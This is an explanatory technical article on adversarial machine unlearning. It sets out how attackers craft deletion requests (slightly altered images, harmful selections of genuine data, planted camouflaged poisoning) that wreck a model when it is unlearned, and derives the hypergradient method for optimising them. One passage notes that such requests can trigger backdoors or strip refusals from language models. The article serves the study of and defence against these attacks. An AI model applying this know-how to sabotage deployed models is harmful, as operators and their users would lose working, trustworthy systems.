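# Finding harmful forget sets by differentiating through machine unlearning

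## Machine unlearning and the requests it accepts

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data. Anyone who controls the contents of a deletion request can use the procedure to damage the model. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut an image classifier's accuracy by about 90 percentage points with requests of 10 to 100 slightly altered images.

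The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. The altered images look almost the same as the originals to a human eye. The model works normally until the operator carries out the unlearning request, which breaks it.

### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

A neural network computes its output from an input and a list of adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. For an image classifier, the output is a probability for each class. The loss measures how wrong that output is. Huang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

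The gradient of the loss, ∇L, holds one number per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Training consists of many gradient steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly against it, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. This lowers the loss on the batch, while changing the minus sign to a plus raises it.

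### What a deletion request asks for

The forget set contains the training examples that the model must unlearn to satisfy a deletion request. X denotes their inputs, which are pixel values for images. The retain set is the rest of the training data. The operator tests accuracy on the holdout set, which was not used in training. After successful unlearning, the model behaves much the same on the forget set as on holdout data, and its accuracy on the retain set is almost unchanged.

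Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch without the forget set, or any procedure with the same result. Because training involves chance (the starting parameters, the order of the examples), two runs give different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines "the same result" in terms of probability distributions, requiring the parameters after unlearning to have the same distribution as the parameters after retraining. Agreement on a finite list of test questions is not enough. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes sharded training, which reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning by planning for deletions in advance. The developer splits the data into fragments and trains a model on each, so a deletion requires retraining on only one fragment.

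Approximate unlearning updates the existing model using less compute than retraining, and the result should be close to what retraining would produce. Some methods come with a proof of how close, under stated assumptions, but the ones that Huang and colleagues attacked do not.

The main motive for machine unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation, in certain cases, to delete their personal data without undue delay. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) counts this among the rights that people exercise most often under the regulation. Whether Article 17 obliges anyone to retrain a model is disputed, and *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two positions. One group of legal scholars argues that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee, so Article 17 supports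 a request for it. CNIL, the French data protection authority, holds that retraining costs so much that the operator may in principle refuse. The cost also multiplies with the number of requests, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report FPF July 2025 Roundtable* (2025) calls retraining in response to many of them impractical. Approximate unlearning would let an operator alter the model without the cost of full retraining.

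### Gradient ascent and its relatives

Gradient ascent (GA) takes the training step with its sign reversed, on the forget set:

θ1 = θ0 + η∇L_f(θ0; X)

Here θ0 stands for the original parameters, θ1 for the updated ones, and L_f(θ0; X) for the average loss on the forget set. A longer run repeats the step from θ1. Huang and colleagues made one pass over the forget set in batches of 128, so a request for 100 images or fewer fits into a single batch and the formula describes practically the whole procedure. (Their optimiser also applied weight decay, which on CIFAR-10 shrinks each parameter by one part in 100,000 per step.)

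This crude update does reasonably well with honest requests. After requests to forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images, the model classified on average 86.7% of the forget set correctly, close to its 88.3% on the holdout set, and it still got 99.4% of the retain set right. Huang and colleagues had chosen the learning rate to produce roughly this behaviour.

The formula has no term for the retain set, so the update does nothing to preserve performance on it. Since the loss has no upper bound, the ascent also has no natural stopping point, and the operator has to find a workable η and number of steps by trial and error. Xu and colleagues note that GA can damage a language model's general text generation. Two common variants are meant to limit these side effects.

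GA_GDR adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises −L_f + L_r, where L_r is the retain loss, and its first step is

θ1 = θ0 + η∇L_f(θ0; X) − η∇L_r(θ0)

GA_KLR penalises departures from the original model's predictions. It minimises −L_f + KL_r, where KL_r is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the updated model's class probabilities and the original model's, averaged over the retain inputs. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

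Neither addition has much effect at the start of a run. A well-trained model already has a low retain loss, so ∇L_r(θ0) is usually small. KL_r starts at zero, its minimum, so its gradient at θ0 is zero and the penalty does not affect the update until the parameters have moved. An operator who relies on either variant has to run it for more than one step.

A different family of methods replaces the small steps with one calculated jump. Suppose that θ0 minimises the total loss over the whole training set. The gradients of all the training examples then add up to zero, so the retain set's total gradient must be −G, where G is the total gradient of the forget set. A Newton step, the textbook move towards the minimum of a function with known curvature, then gives

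θ1 = θ0 + H⁻¹G

where H is the Hessian of the total retain loss: the matrix of its second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Influence-function unlearning rests on the same idea. As Shafi K. P. and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how the model would change if the data were gone and then applies that change. If the loss were quadratic, the Newton jump would land exactly on the retrained model. For a neural network it is an approximation, because the loss is not quadratic and training rarely ends at a true minimum. It is also expensive: with ten million parameters, H has 10¹⁴ entries. Huang and colleagues attacked GA and its two variants, and did not try inverse-Hessian updates.

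### Three kinds of harmful request

An unlearning procedure takes a model and a forget set and returns a new model. Its designers generally assume that the forget set came from the training data. *Unlearn and Burn* starts from the observation that the usual protocol does not enforce this. GA, for example, will compute a gradient on any images it is given.

So an attacker can submit a request to unlearn data that was never in the training set. In the main experiments, this data consists of real training images with slightly altered pixels. The attacker may well have the originals, having contributed them, but can also start from images in an unrelated dataset or even random pixels. The aim may be general damage or a targeted failure, for instance on one class of image. Exact unlearning is, in principle, immune to such requests, because removing an example that isn't in the training set leaves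 the set unchanged, and retraining on it produces an undamaged model. Approximate updates are vulnerable because they compute the change to the model from the submitted data.

A forget request can also be harmful when it contains only genuine training data. The requester may be entitled to have each example removed, but unlearning them together can do harm. Huang and colleagues found such sets for GA even when the operator replaces each submitted image with its closest match in the stored training set, which keeps out altered pixels. Retraining only partly solves the problem, since an attacker can choose examples that the model needs.

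The remaining kind uses data planted before training for later deletion. The attacker contributes some examples that would make the model misbehave and others that cancel their effect. A model trained on both passes its tests. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the cancelling examples, and the model starts to misbehave. Jimmy Di and others described this in 2022 as camouflaged poisoning, and Huang and colleagues list it among the known side effects of unlearning. Exact unlearning doesn't help, because the attacker wants a model retrained without the cancelling examples. Xu and colleagues report that in language models, prepared data and malicious requests can activate backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off) or remove a model's refusals.

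An operator who compares requests with stored training data may catch foreign or altered examples, but this check cannot expose a harmful selection or planted data, because those examples were in the training set.

### White-box and black-box access

How an attacker finds a harmful forget set depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can differentiate through it to compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the damage. With black-box access, the attacker sees only loss values, not the parameters or architecture, and has to try variations to estimate which changes would increase the damage. In both settings, Huang and colleagues first assume that the attacker holds some of the training data and knows which unlearning algorithm the operator runs, then later relax both assumptions.

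Black-box access may be harder to obtain in practice than white-box access, even though it sounds like the weaker assumption. The attacker needs the loss after unlearning, so each observation requires a trial run of the unlearning procedure on a candidate forget set, followed by a measurement on retain data. A deletion service that processes each request once and permanently does not allow such trial runs. A white-box attacker with a copy of the parameters and some suitable data can run the unlearning privately as often as necessary and submit only the finished forget set. Models with published parameters would be the obvious targets if their operators also accepted deletion requests and acted on them by unlearning.

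### Unlearning on request in 2026

That last condition is mostly unmet in 2026, because unlearning at a user's request is still largely a research proposal. Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes that privacy teams usually delete the source data wherever it is stored and keep it out of future training runs, but don't change the models that have already learned from it. An operator can guarantee and audit this exclusion, whereas Kota writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that unlearning is "not yet reliable or verifiable enough to anchor compliance". Kota adds that no enforcement case has tested this position.

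At least one large developer has a published policy that fits the description. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user who switches off training keeps new conversations out of future models, but the user's earlier data remains in models already trained.

Legal demands for unlearning are growing faster than the ability to meet them. According to a report published by the EDPB (2025), the available methods for erasing data from AI models come from early-stage academic research, and Grasshoff and colleagues conclude a year later that operators still cannot technically meet many of the GDPR's requirements. In India, the Delhi High Court ruled in May 2026 that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. Mishra (2026) interviewed experts about the ruling for *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, and they doubted that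 anyone can yet guarantee complete removal of data from a trained model. Removal is also hard to verify. In a controlled study described in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but reworded questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

The attack threatens services that operators may build in the future more than those they run today. Huang and colleagues rated the immediate risk as low for the same reason in 2024, and intended their results as a warning to the first operators to deploy unlearning.

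## The search for a harmful forget set as a two-level problem

An attacker has to judge a candidate forget set by the model it would leave behind. Write U(θ0, X) for the parameters that come out of the operator's unlearning run when it starts from the original parameters θ0 and receives the inputs X. This run is the inner procedure. The attacker scores X by the retain loss after it:

g(X) = L_r(U(θ0, X))

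and looks for the X that makes this score as high as possible. The function g is the outer objective. For GA with a request that fits into one batch, it becomes

g(X) = L_r(θ0 + η∇L_f(θ0; X))

The submitted pixels appear only inside the gradient. They affect the retain loss by moving the parameters and in no other way.

Huang and colleagues search for a good X by gradient ascent on g. They start from genuine images, compute how g changes with each pixel, and move all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises g. They repeat this 5,000 times in some settings and keep the labels fixed. This ascent is separate from the operator's GA, which changes the model's parameters to raise the forget loss. The attacker changes pixels to raise the retain loss after GA, and each step of the attack includes a complete simulated unlearning run.

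The search finds a local optimum at best. Other forget sets may do more damage than those the attacker finds, so the accuracy drops in such experiments are lower bounds on the worst-case drop.

### A finite run in place of a minimum

Papers on this kind of attack often call the problem bilevel. In mathematics, the term has a stricter meaning, which is that one optimisation problem is a constraint on another. *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps* (Arbel and Mairal, 2022) describes this as a game in which a leader moves first, anticipating that a follower will then optimise its own objective.

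A standard example in machine learning is the choice of training settings, which Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, write in roughly this form:

minimise E(w_λ, λ) over λ, where w_λ minimises L_λ(w)

Here λ could be the strength of a penalty on large parameters, L_λ the training loss with that penalty, and E the error on validation data. The parameters w_λ are defined as whatever minimises L_λ, regardless of the algorithm used to find them.

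That causes trouble when L_λ has several minimisers, because the leader's score then depends on which one the follower picks. Neural networks usually have several. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that a model with more parameters than data points typically has infinitely many optimal solutions. The classical remedy is to assume that the follower picks either the best or the worst minimiser for the leader. Arbel and Mairal consider both assumptions unrealistic for much of machine learning. They instead add a selection map to the problem, which is a rule that returns one particular solution, such as the point that gradient descent reaches from a given start.

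Franceschi and colleagues replace the minimiser with the result of T steps of a specified algorithm, so the leader's score becomes E(w_T, λ). They prove that the solutions of this finite version approach those of the bilevel problem as T grows, provided, among other conditions, that L_λ has exactly one minimiser for every λ and that the algorithm converges to it uniformly in λ. If L_λ has several minimisers, the algorithm may converge to one that gives the leader a worse score than another would. They also remark that the finite run, which resembles training that stops early, can be considered "valid in its own right".

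The attacker's problem is of this finite kind. An operator runs GA with a chosen learning rate and number of steps, and the attacker cares about the parameters at the end of that run. Weight decay aside, these parameters don't approximate a minimum of GA's objective −L_f, which has none because the forget loss has no upper bound. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, describes the objective as having no stationary point, meaning no parameters at which the gradient is zero and the updates would stop.

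Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, trace this behaviour to the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into class probabilities. The derivative is p − e_y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. It shrinks towards zero during training, as p approaches e_y, but grows during ascent, as p moves away from e_y. With two classes, its length is √2(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability of the correct class, so it is 0.014 when p_y is 0.99 and 1.40 when p_y is 0.01. The derivative therefore gets larger as the model gets worse, and levels off at a nonzero value. Garg and colleagues prove that if the loss goes to infinity under ascent, the logits do too, and that the final layer's weights or gradients then grow without bound.

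Experiments on language models are consistent with this. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a "catastrophic collapse" under GA, in which the model's usefulness quickly drops to zero and the quality of forgetting improves only briefly before it falls too. The model's output can drift from the original as fast as linearly in the number of steps. In the experiments in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, the retain loss exploded within tens of steps. A GA run is therefore usable only if the operator stops it early, before the model collapses. If g were defined using the minimiser of −L_f, it would be undefined for GA.

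The variants with a retain term are less clear-cut. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* reports that the retain term can hold the run at a stationary point, but Garg and colleagues saw weights grow excessively even with it. A stationary point also need not be a minimum. If a network can become ever more wrong about one forget example while its retain loss stays bounded, then −L_f + L_r has no minimum either.

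*Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the bilevel notation but solves the finite problem, computing the result of a fixed number of steps. It defines the unlearned model as a minimiser, which may not exist because the forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed.

The learning rate, the number of steps and the starting point are all part of the definition of g, so an attacker who assumes the wrong learning rate is maximizing the wrong function. Many bilevel algorithms save time with a warm start, which begins each inner run from the parameters left by the previous outer step. Vicol and colleagues found that this can lead to different solutions from a cold start, which begins the inner run afresh each time. The attacker needs a cold start because the operator will run the unlearning once, from θ0.

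The usual way to get the gradient of g is to differentiate through every step of the inner run. *Bilevel methods for image reconstruction* (2021) notes that this gradient is always accurate for the finite run but not for the original bilevel problem. This drawback does not affect the attacker, whose original problem is the finite run. However, the accuracy depends on reproducing the operator's run, including its random choices. If the operator uses GA_GDR with random batches of retain data, the same X gives slightly different parameters each time, and the attacker has to raise g on average.

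### What the attacker varies and what counts as harm

The variables in X can be pixel values. A request with 100 CIFAR-10 images contains 307,200 of them (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker can shift each by any small amount. To keep the changes inconspicuous, the attacker can set a maximum distance from the original images and pull the altered ones back within it after every step.

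An attacker who must submit unaltered training data can only choose which examples to include in the forget set. The outer variables are then weights, one per training example, set to 1 for examples in the forget set and 0 for the rest. There are about 10³¹² ways to choose 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and weights restricted to 0 and 1 can't change gradually from one choice to another. Fan and colleagues therefore let the weights take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, then choose the examples with the largest weights.

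The search over pixels most closely resembles dataset distillation, which Vicol and colleagues describe as learning a small set of synthetic examples such that a model trained on them performs well on the original, much larger dataset. In both problems, the outer variables are inputs and the outer objective is a loss on data that the attacker or distiller leaves unchanged. The forget-set attack reverses the direction of both optimizations, because unlearning updates the model to increase the loss on the learned examples, and the attacker wants the loss on the other data to be high.

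Huang and colleagues unlearn only the attacker's images. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out that malicious requests to a large system would arrive mixed with ordinary ones, and hypothesizes that the ordinary ones may sometimes protect the model. Arithmetic supports this hypothesis for GA. If ten of the attacker's images share a batch of 128 with other people's, they supply about 8% of the terms in the averaged gradient instead of all of them. The attacker also can't compute g exactly, because it now depends on data the attacker hasn't seen. Nobody has shown how much of the damage would remain when requests are mixed.

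The attacker defines harm by choosing the function to put in place of L_r. An attacker who wants general damage uses the average loss on the whole retain set. For a targeted attack, Huang and colleagues computed the loss only on examples of one CIFAR-10 class. They report large accuracy drops on the target classes in attacks that kept the drop on the other classes below 10%.

The harm may also be a failure to forget. Fan and colleagues look for the forget set on which the model's loss is lowest after unlearning, meaning the examples it still recognises after it has supposedly forgotten them. They did this to test unlearning methods under the hardest conditions, and general accuracy does not suffer. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) instead proposes requests that disturb the model's estimates of its own uncertainty while preserving the predicted labels, so a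 test of accuracy alone would miss the damage.

An attacker might also want to waste the operator's computing time. Altering pixels won't do this if the operator runs GA for a fixed number of steps, since a step takes the same time whatever the images contain. The sharded training described earlier is more vulnerable, because a request with one example from each fragment forces the operator to retrain on all of them. The outer objective is then the number of fragments the request affects. The attacker needs to know or guess how the operator divided the data, but doesn't need gradients.

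Honest users can also submit harmful forget sets. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that forget sets chosen in good faith often fail to match what a language model has memorised, and that this mismatch destabilises unlearning and lowers the model's overall performance. The attacker's optimisation looks for extreme cases of the same weakness.

### Adversarial examples and data poisoning

The altered images resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. To create an adversarial example, an attacker changes x to raise the loss ℓ(θ0; x) while the parameters θ0 stay fixed. In the unlearning attack, it doesn't matter whether the original model classifies the altered images correctly, because the errors occur on ordinary images that the attacker has not changed. Huang and colleagues call this a more challenging goal because the attacker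 has to fool a model that will exist only after unlearning.

Data poisoning, where the attacker adds or alters training examples to produce a worse model, is closer. It also has two levels, with the whole training run as the inner procedure. But poisoned examples supply only part of the gradient in each pass over the data, whereas a deletion request supplies the entire gradient of a one-step GA update. An attacker who submits deletion requests also acts on a finished model and doesn't have to anticipate how training will go.

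The two attacks happen at different times but are similar, because a GA step on an example is an ordinary training step with a negative learning rate. An operator who applies GA to unchecked inputs therefore lets whoever submits them apply reversed training steps to the model on data of their choice.

The planted-data attacks described earlier use both routes. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), for example, the attacker places a trigger pattern in the future forget set and in training images of a target class. After unlearning, only the link between the trigger and the target class remains. In the search over g(X), θ0 is given and only the deletion request matters.

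### A linear model that unlearning turns upside down

None of these definitions guarantees that a harmful X exists within a small distance of an honest one. Huang and colleagues prove that such an X exists for a linear model simple enough to work through by hand.

Each input x is a list of d numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Its label y is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a fixed, hidden plane x lies. The predictor is another list of d numbers, h, and its prediction for y is the sign of the dot product h·x. The prediction is correct when the margin, y(h·x), is positive.

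Learning adds up y·x over the n training examples, and unlearning subtracts the same terms for the forget set:

ĥ = Σ_train y·x

U(ĥ, forget set) = ĥ − Σ_forget y·x

This is a simple form of gradient ascent. If the loss on one example is −y(h·x), its gradient with respect to h is −y·x. One descent step from zero on the summed gradient, with a learning rate of 1, gives ĥ, and one ascent step on the forget set subtracts the forget terms. If the forget set contains only genuine training examples, the result is the sum over the retain set, which is exactly the predictor that learning from the retain set alone would have produced.

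When d is large, the random inputs have lengths close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, with dot products of size about 1/√d. The margin of a training example under ĥ is therefore about 1 from the example itself, plus a small positive or negative contribution from each of the others. If n is small enough compared with d, ĥ classifies the whole training set correctly.

Now the attacker shifts each forget input by a distance ε along the learned predictor, in the direction of its label:

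x′ = x + ε·y·ĥ/‖ĥ‖

where ‖ĥ‖ is the length of ĥ. Since y² = 1, the term that the operator subtracts is y·x′ = y·x + ε·ĥ/‖ĥ‖. Every altered example contains the same small piece of ĥ, whatever its label, and these pieces add up. After unlearning m of them, the operator has

h̃ = (1 − εm/‖ĥ‖)·ĥ − Σ_forget y·x

The coefficient of ĥ becomes negative once εm exceeds ‖ĥ‖. Because ĥ is a sum of n nearly perpendicular unit vectors, ‖ĥ‖ is about √n, so the attacker needs slightly more than √n/ε examples. The attacker has to know ĥ and the forget set, but doesn't need to know anything about the retain set.

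Take n = 100 training examples in d = 200,000 dimensions, with a shift of ε = 0.5 and a forget set of m = 40. The length of ĥ is about √100 = 10, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.5·40/10 = −1, and

h̃ = −ĥ − Σ_forget y·x

For a retained example, −ĥ contributes about −1 to the margin, give or take 0.02. The subtracted sum contributes 40 dot products of around 0.002 each, with random signs, which typically total about 0.014. The margin is therefore very close to −1, and the predictor misclassifies all 60 retained examples. An honest request to unlearn the same 40 examples would have left all 60 margins near +1.

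The published proof is a little loose here. It gives h̃ = cĥ for some negative c, which omits the subtracted forget examples. The conclusion still holds, because the sum of those examples is nearly perpendicular to every retained example and cannot turn a margin of −1 positive. On the original forget examples, it pushes the margins down to about −2. The proof also bounds the small contributions as if they all had the same sign. For n = 100 and a 5% chance of failure, that bound would require roughly 675,000 dimensions just to show that ĥ fits its training data. In practice the contributions largely cancel, and 200,000 dimensions are plenty.

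The predictor goes abruptly from working to useless. With 19 altered examples, the coefficient of ĥ is 0.05, and the predictor almost certainly classifies every retained example correctly. With 21, the coefficient is −0.05, and the predictor misclassifies all of them.

However, a shift of 0.5 is half the length of the inputs. Smaller shifts require larger forget sets, and the forget set can't be larger than the training set, so the construction works only if the shift ε is greater than about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for n = 100 training examples. The shift can shrink as n grows, but d then has to grow faster than n².

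The example shows a limit of exact unlearning. This unlearning rule gives the same result as retraining for every genuine forget set, yet altered inputs can still reverse its predictions. Actual retraining would still be safe, but a shortcut that matches it on genuine requests isn't guaranteed to be, because the two may differ on other inputs.

A positive result about GA has the same gap. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) shows that a single ascent step of the right size successfully unlearns a training example in linear models and two-layer networks, if the inputs have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. Gaussian inputs like the ones above satisfy these conditions with high probability. Unlearning counts as successful here if the new parameters point in nearly the same direction as an approximate solution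 of the training problem without that example. The guarantee covers only examples in the training set, so it is compatible with Huang and colleagues' theorem, in which the attacker submits examples that are not in that set.

It is doubtful how much the linear case explains about neural networks, for reasons Huang and colleagues give themselves. A linear model lacks the complex nonlinearity of a network. The proof also requires n to be far below d, and in that regime the predictor cannot do well on new data. In the worked example it would classify only about 50.6% of new inputs correctly, barely better than chance. The attack therefore ruins a predictor that has memorised its training set and learned almost nothing else, whereas the image classifiers in the experiments recognised new images well.

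The most important difference is that the linear rule adds up the contributions of the forget set, while GA in the experiments averages the gradients. Under the linear rule, 40 examples have 40 times the effect of one. If that rule used an average instead, the altered part of the request would remove ε/‖ĥ‖ = 0.05 of ĥ however many examples the attacker submitted, and the predictor would still work. Yet ten images were enough to ruin the CIFAR-10 classifier, so adding up many small contributions can't explain the damage there. Huang and colleagues suspect that small changes to the pixels cause much larger changes in a network's gradients, whereas in the linear model, moving an input by ε moves its gradient by exactly ε.

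## Computing the gradient through the unlearning update

To raise the retain loss after unlearning, the attacker needs to know how fast that loss changes with each pixel value in the request. The chain rule gives all of these rates from one unlearning run and one backward pass through it. The rates form the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the outer objective g(X) taken through the inner procedure. A request for 100 CIFAR-10 images has 307,200 pixel values, so measuring the rates by changing one value at a time and rerunning the unlearning would take at least that many runs for each step of the search.

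### One ascent step

For a request that fits into one batch, GA computes θ1 = θ0 + η∇_θL_f(θ0; X), where the subscript θ marks derivatives in the parameters. Suppose the attacker changes one pixel value x_j by a small amount δ. The original parameters θ0 don't depend on the request, so θ1 changes only through the forget gradient, by approximately

δ · η · ∂/∂x_j ∇_θL_f(θ0; X)

This is a vector with one entry per parameter. The retain loss then changes by the dot product of this vector with v = ∇L_r(θ1), the retain gradient at the new parameters. Dividing by δ and collecting the results for all pixels gives

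∇g(X) = η∇_X⟨∇_θL_f(θ0; X), v⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ stands for the dot product and ∇_X for derivatives in the pixels.

On the right-hand side, v is held constant. Its value depends on X through θ1, but the chain rule has already accounted for that dependence. A program that also differentiates v computes the gradient of a different function.

Each second derivative in the formula is taken with respect to one parameter and one pixel, so the formula contains a mixed-derivative product. It doesn't contain the Hessian of the forget loss, whose entries are second derivatives with respect to two parameters. Huang and colleagues say their method uses Hessian-vector products, the usual name for the programming technique. Strictly, a Hessian-vector product appears only when unlearning takes a second step, which it didn't for any of their requests of up to 100 images.

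Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for smooth functions, the same hypergradient has another form:

∇g(X) = η · d/dr ∇_XL_f(θ0 + rv; X), at r = 0

An attacker follows the gradient ∇_XL_f to make ordinary adversarial examples. The hypergradient measures how this gradient changes as the parameters start to move along v, the direction in which the retain loss rises fastest at θ1. So a pixel can have a large effect on the forget loss but be useless for the unlearning attack, if moving the parameters slightly along v would not change that effect.

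The attacker's aim affects the calculation only through v. For a targeted attack on one class, v is the gradient of the loss on examples of that class. The calculation is simpler if the attacker selects genuine examples instead of altering pixels. If the loss of example i has weight w_i in the forget loss, so that L_f is the sum of w_i·ℓ_i divided by a fixed number m, then the derivative of g with respect to w_i is (η/m)⟨∇_θℓ_i(θ0), v⟩, which contains no second derivatives of the forget loss.

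### Several steps

A longer GA run repeats the update with the same X:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η∇_θL_f(θ_t; X), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

With two steps, a pixel affects θ2 in two ways. It changes the gradient computed at the second step, as in the one-step case, and it also changes θ1, where the second step starts. If θ1 shifts by a small vector d, the forget gradient there shifts by H_1d, so θ2 shifts by d + ηH_1d, where H_t is the Hessian of the forget loss with respect to the parameters, evaluated at θ_t. The Hessian-vector product (HVP) comes from this change in θ1.

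To keep track of both effects, the calculation works backwards from the end of the run. Let a_t be the gradient of the final retain loss with respect to θ_t, with the pixels in the remaining steps fixed. It starts at the end with

a_T = ∇L_r(θ_T)

and each earlier value follows from the next one:

a_t = (I + ηH_t)a_{t+1}

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. At every step, the attacker also adds the direct effect of the pixels on that step's gradient:

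∇g(X) = η Σ ∇_X⟨∇_θL_f(θ_t; X), a_{t+1}⟩, summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

A run of T steps therefore needs T mixed-derivative products but only T − 1 HVPs, because the sum does not use a_0. When T = 1, the sum has one term and a_1 is the earlier vector v.

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) derived this recursion before the attack existed, in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*. Their derivation covers any training procedure whose steps are smooth functions of the current state and some outer variables. Each step has two matrices of derivatives, A_t with respect to the previous state and B_t with respect to the outer variables. For GA, A_t is I + ηH_t and B_t contains η times the mixed derivatives. Their equations are correct, but the loop in their printed pseudo-code ends too early and omits the first step's contribution, so it would return zero for a one-step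 run.

When the request is larger than a batch, the sum for each image has a mixed-derivative term only at the steps that use that image. For example, an operator with a batch size of 128 splits 200 images into batches of 128 and 72, so one pass takes two steps, and H_1 is the Hessian of the loss on the second batch. The images in the first batch affect the final parameters only through θ1, so their hypergradient includes the factor I + ηH_1. That factor depends on the second batch, so the attacker can't optimise the two batches separately.

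Training on the retain loss as well, as GA_GDR does, changes the recursion to

a_t = (I + ηH_t − ηH_r(θ_t))a_{t+1}

where H_r is the Hessian of the retain loss. The mixed-derivative products keep their form because the retain loss doesn't contain the submitted images. GA_KLR replaces H_r with the Hessian of its divergence penalty. In a one-step run this factor isn't used at all, so a retain term can affect the hypergradient only by changing θ1 and with it v.

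Because of the plus sign in I + ηH_t, each GA step stretches a vector along directions of positive curvature. Ordinary training on the same loss would give I − ηH_t, which shrinks the vector along those directions if the learning rate is small enough, so early differences tend to fade. In GA, if ηH_t multiplies some direction by 0.1 at every step, a disturbance to θ1 along that direction grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and is about 107 times as large after 49 further steps. The images' effect on the early steps can therefore dominate the hypergradient, which may become very large just as the run becomes unstable. The Hessian of the retain term counteracts this stretching wherever the retain loss has positive curvature.

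### A worked example

A model with one parameter θ and a forget set with one input x is small enough to calculate by hand. Let the losses be

L_f = ½(θx − y)² and L_r = ½(θ − 1)²

with θ0 = 1, x = 1, y = 0.5 and η = 0.1. The retain loss is zero at the start, so the original model is perfect on the retain data. Its prediction for the forget example is 1, while the label is 0.5. The attacker may change x but not y.

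The forget gradient is x(θx − y), which is 0.5 at θ0. One ascent step therefore gives

θ1 = 1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 1.05

The retain gradient at this point is v = θ1 − 1 = 0.05. The mixed derivative is the derivative of x(θx − y) with respect to x, which is 2θx − y, or 1.5 at θ0. The hypergradient is

0.1 · 1.5 · 0.05 = 0.0075

The result is positive, so the attacker should increase x. We can check the result by finite differences, rerunning the unlearning with x = 1.01 and x = 0.99. The retain losses are 0.00132664 and 0.00117661, and their difference divided by 0.02 is 0.0075015. If a program differentiated v as well, it would get 0.015, twice the right answer.

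For two steps, the forget gradient at θ1 is 1.05 − 0.5 = 0.55, so

θ2 = 1.05 + 0.1 · 0.55 = 1.105

The backward pass starts with a_2 = θ2 − 1 = 0.105. At θ1, the mixed derivative is 2 · 1.05 − 0.5 = 1.6, so the second step contributes 0.1 · 1.6 · 0.105 = 0.0168. The Hessian of the forget loss is x² = 1, which gives

a_1 = (1 + 0.1 · 1) · 0.105 = 0.1155

The first step then contributes 0.1 · 1.5 · 0.1155 = 0.017325, and the hypergradient is

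0.0168 + 0.017325 = 0.034125

The two-step retain losses are 0.00586169 at x = 1.01 and 0.00517902 at x = 0.99, which gives a slope of about 0.03413. This check is precise enough to reveal a missing Hessian, since leaving out the factor 1.1 would give 0.03255, about 5% too low. The loop in the 2017 pseudo-code ends early, so it would return only the second step's contribution, 0.0168.

An attacker can test code for a real network in the same way without varying every pixel separately. They can choose a random direction in pixel space, move all the images slightly forwards and backwards along it, and compare the measured slope with the dot product of that direction and the hypergradient. This takes two unlearning runs.

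### Products without matrices

In the example, the second derivatives were single numbers. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill about 480 terabytes at four bytes each. The matrix of mixed derivatives for 100 CIFAR-10 images has 11 million times 307,200 entries and would need over 13 terabytes. The vector a_t takes up only 44 megabytes. Since the recursion uses the matrices only to multiply this vector, the attacker can compute the products without building the matrices.

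Automatic differentiation makes this possible. A program that computes a loss consists of many simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, whose derivatives are known. The software records these operations and combines their derivatives using the chain rule. In reverse mode, which machine-learning researchers call backpropagation, it works from the loss back to the inputs. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output with respect to all the inputs, however many there are.

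The gradient itself is a long vector, so differentiating each of its entries separately would take 11 million backward passes. The way around this is to combine the entries into one number first:

s = ⟨∇_θL_f(θ_t; X), a⟩

where a is a constant vector. The software computes the forget gradient by backpropagation and records the operations of that computation as well. It then takes the dot product with a and backpropagates from s. The derivative of s with respect to the parameters is H_ta, the HVP, while its derivative with respect to the pixels is the mixed-derivative product. The same backward pass can return both.

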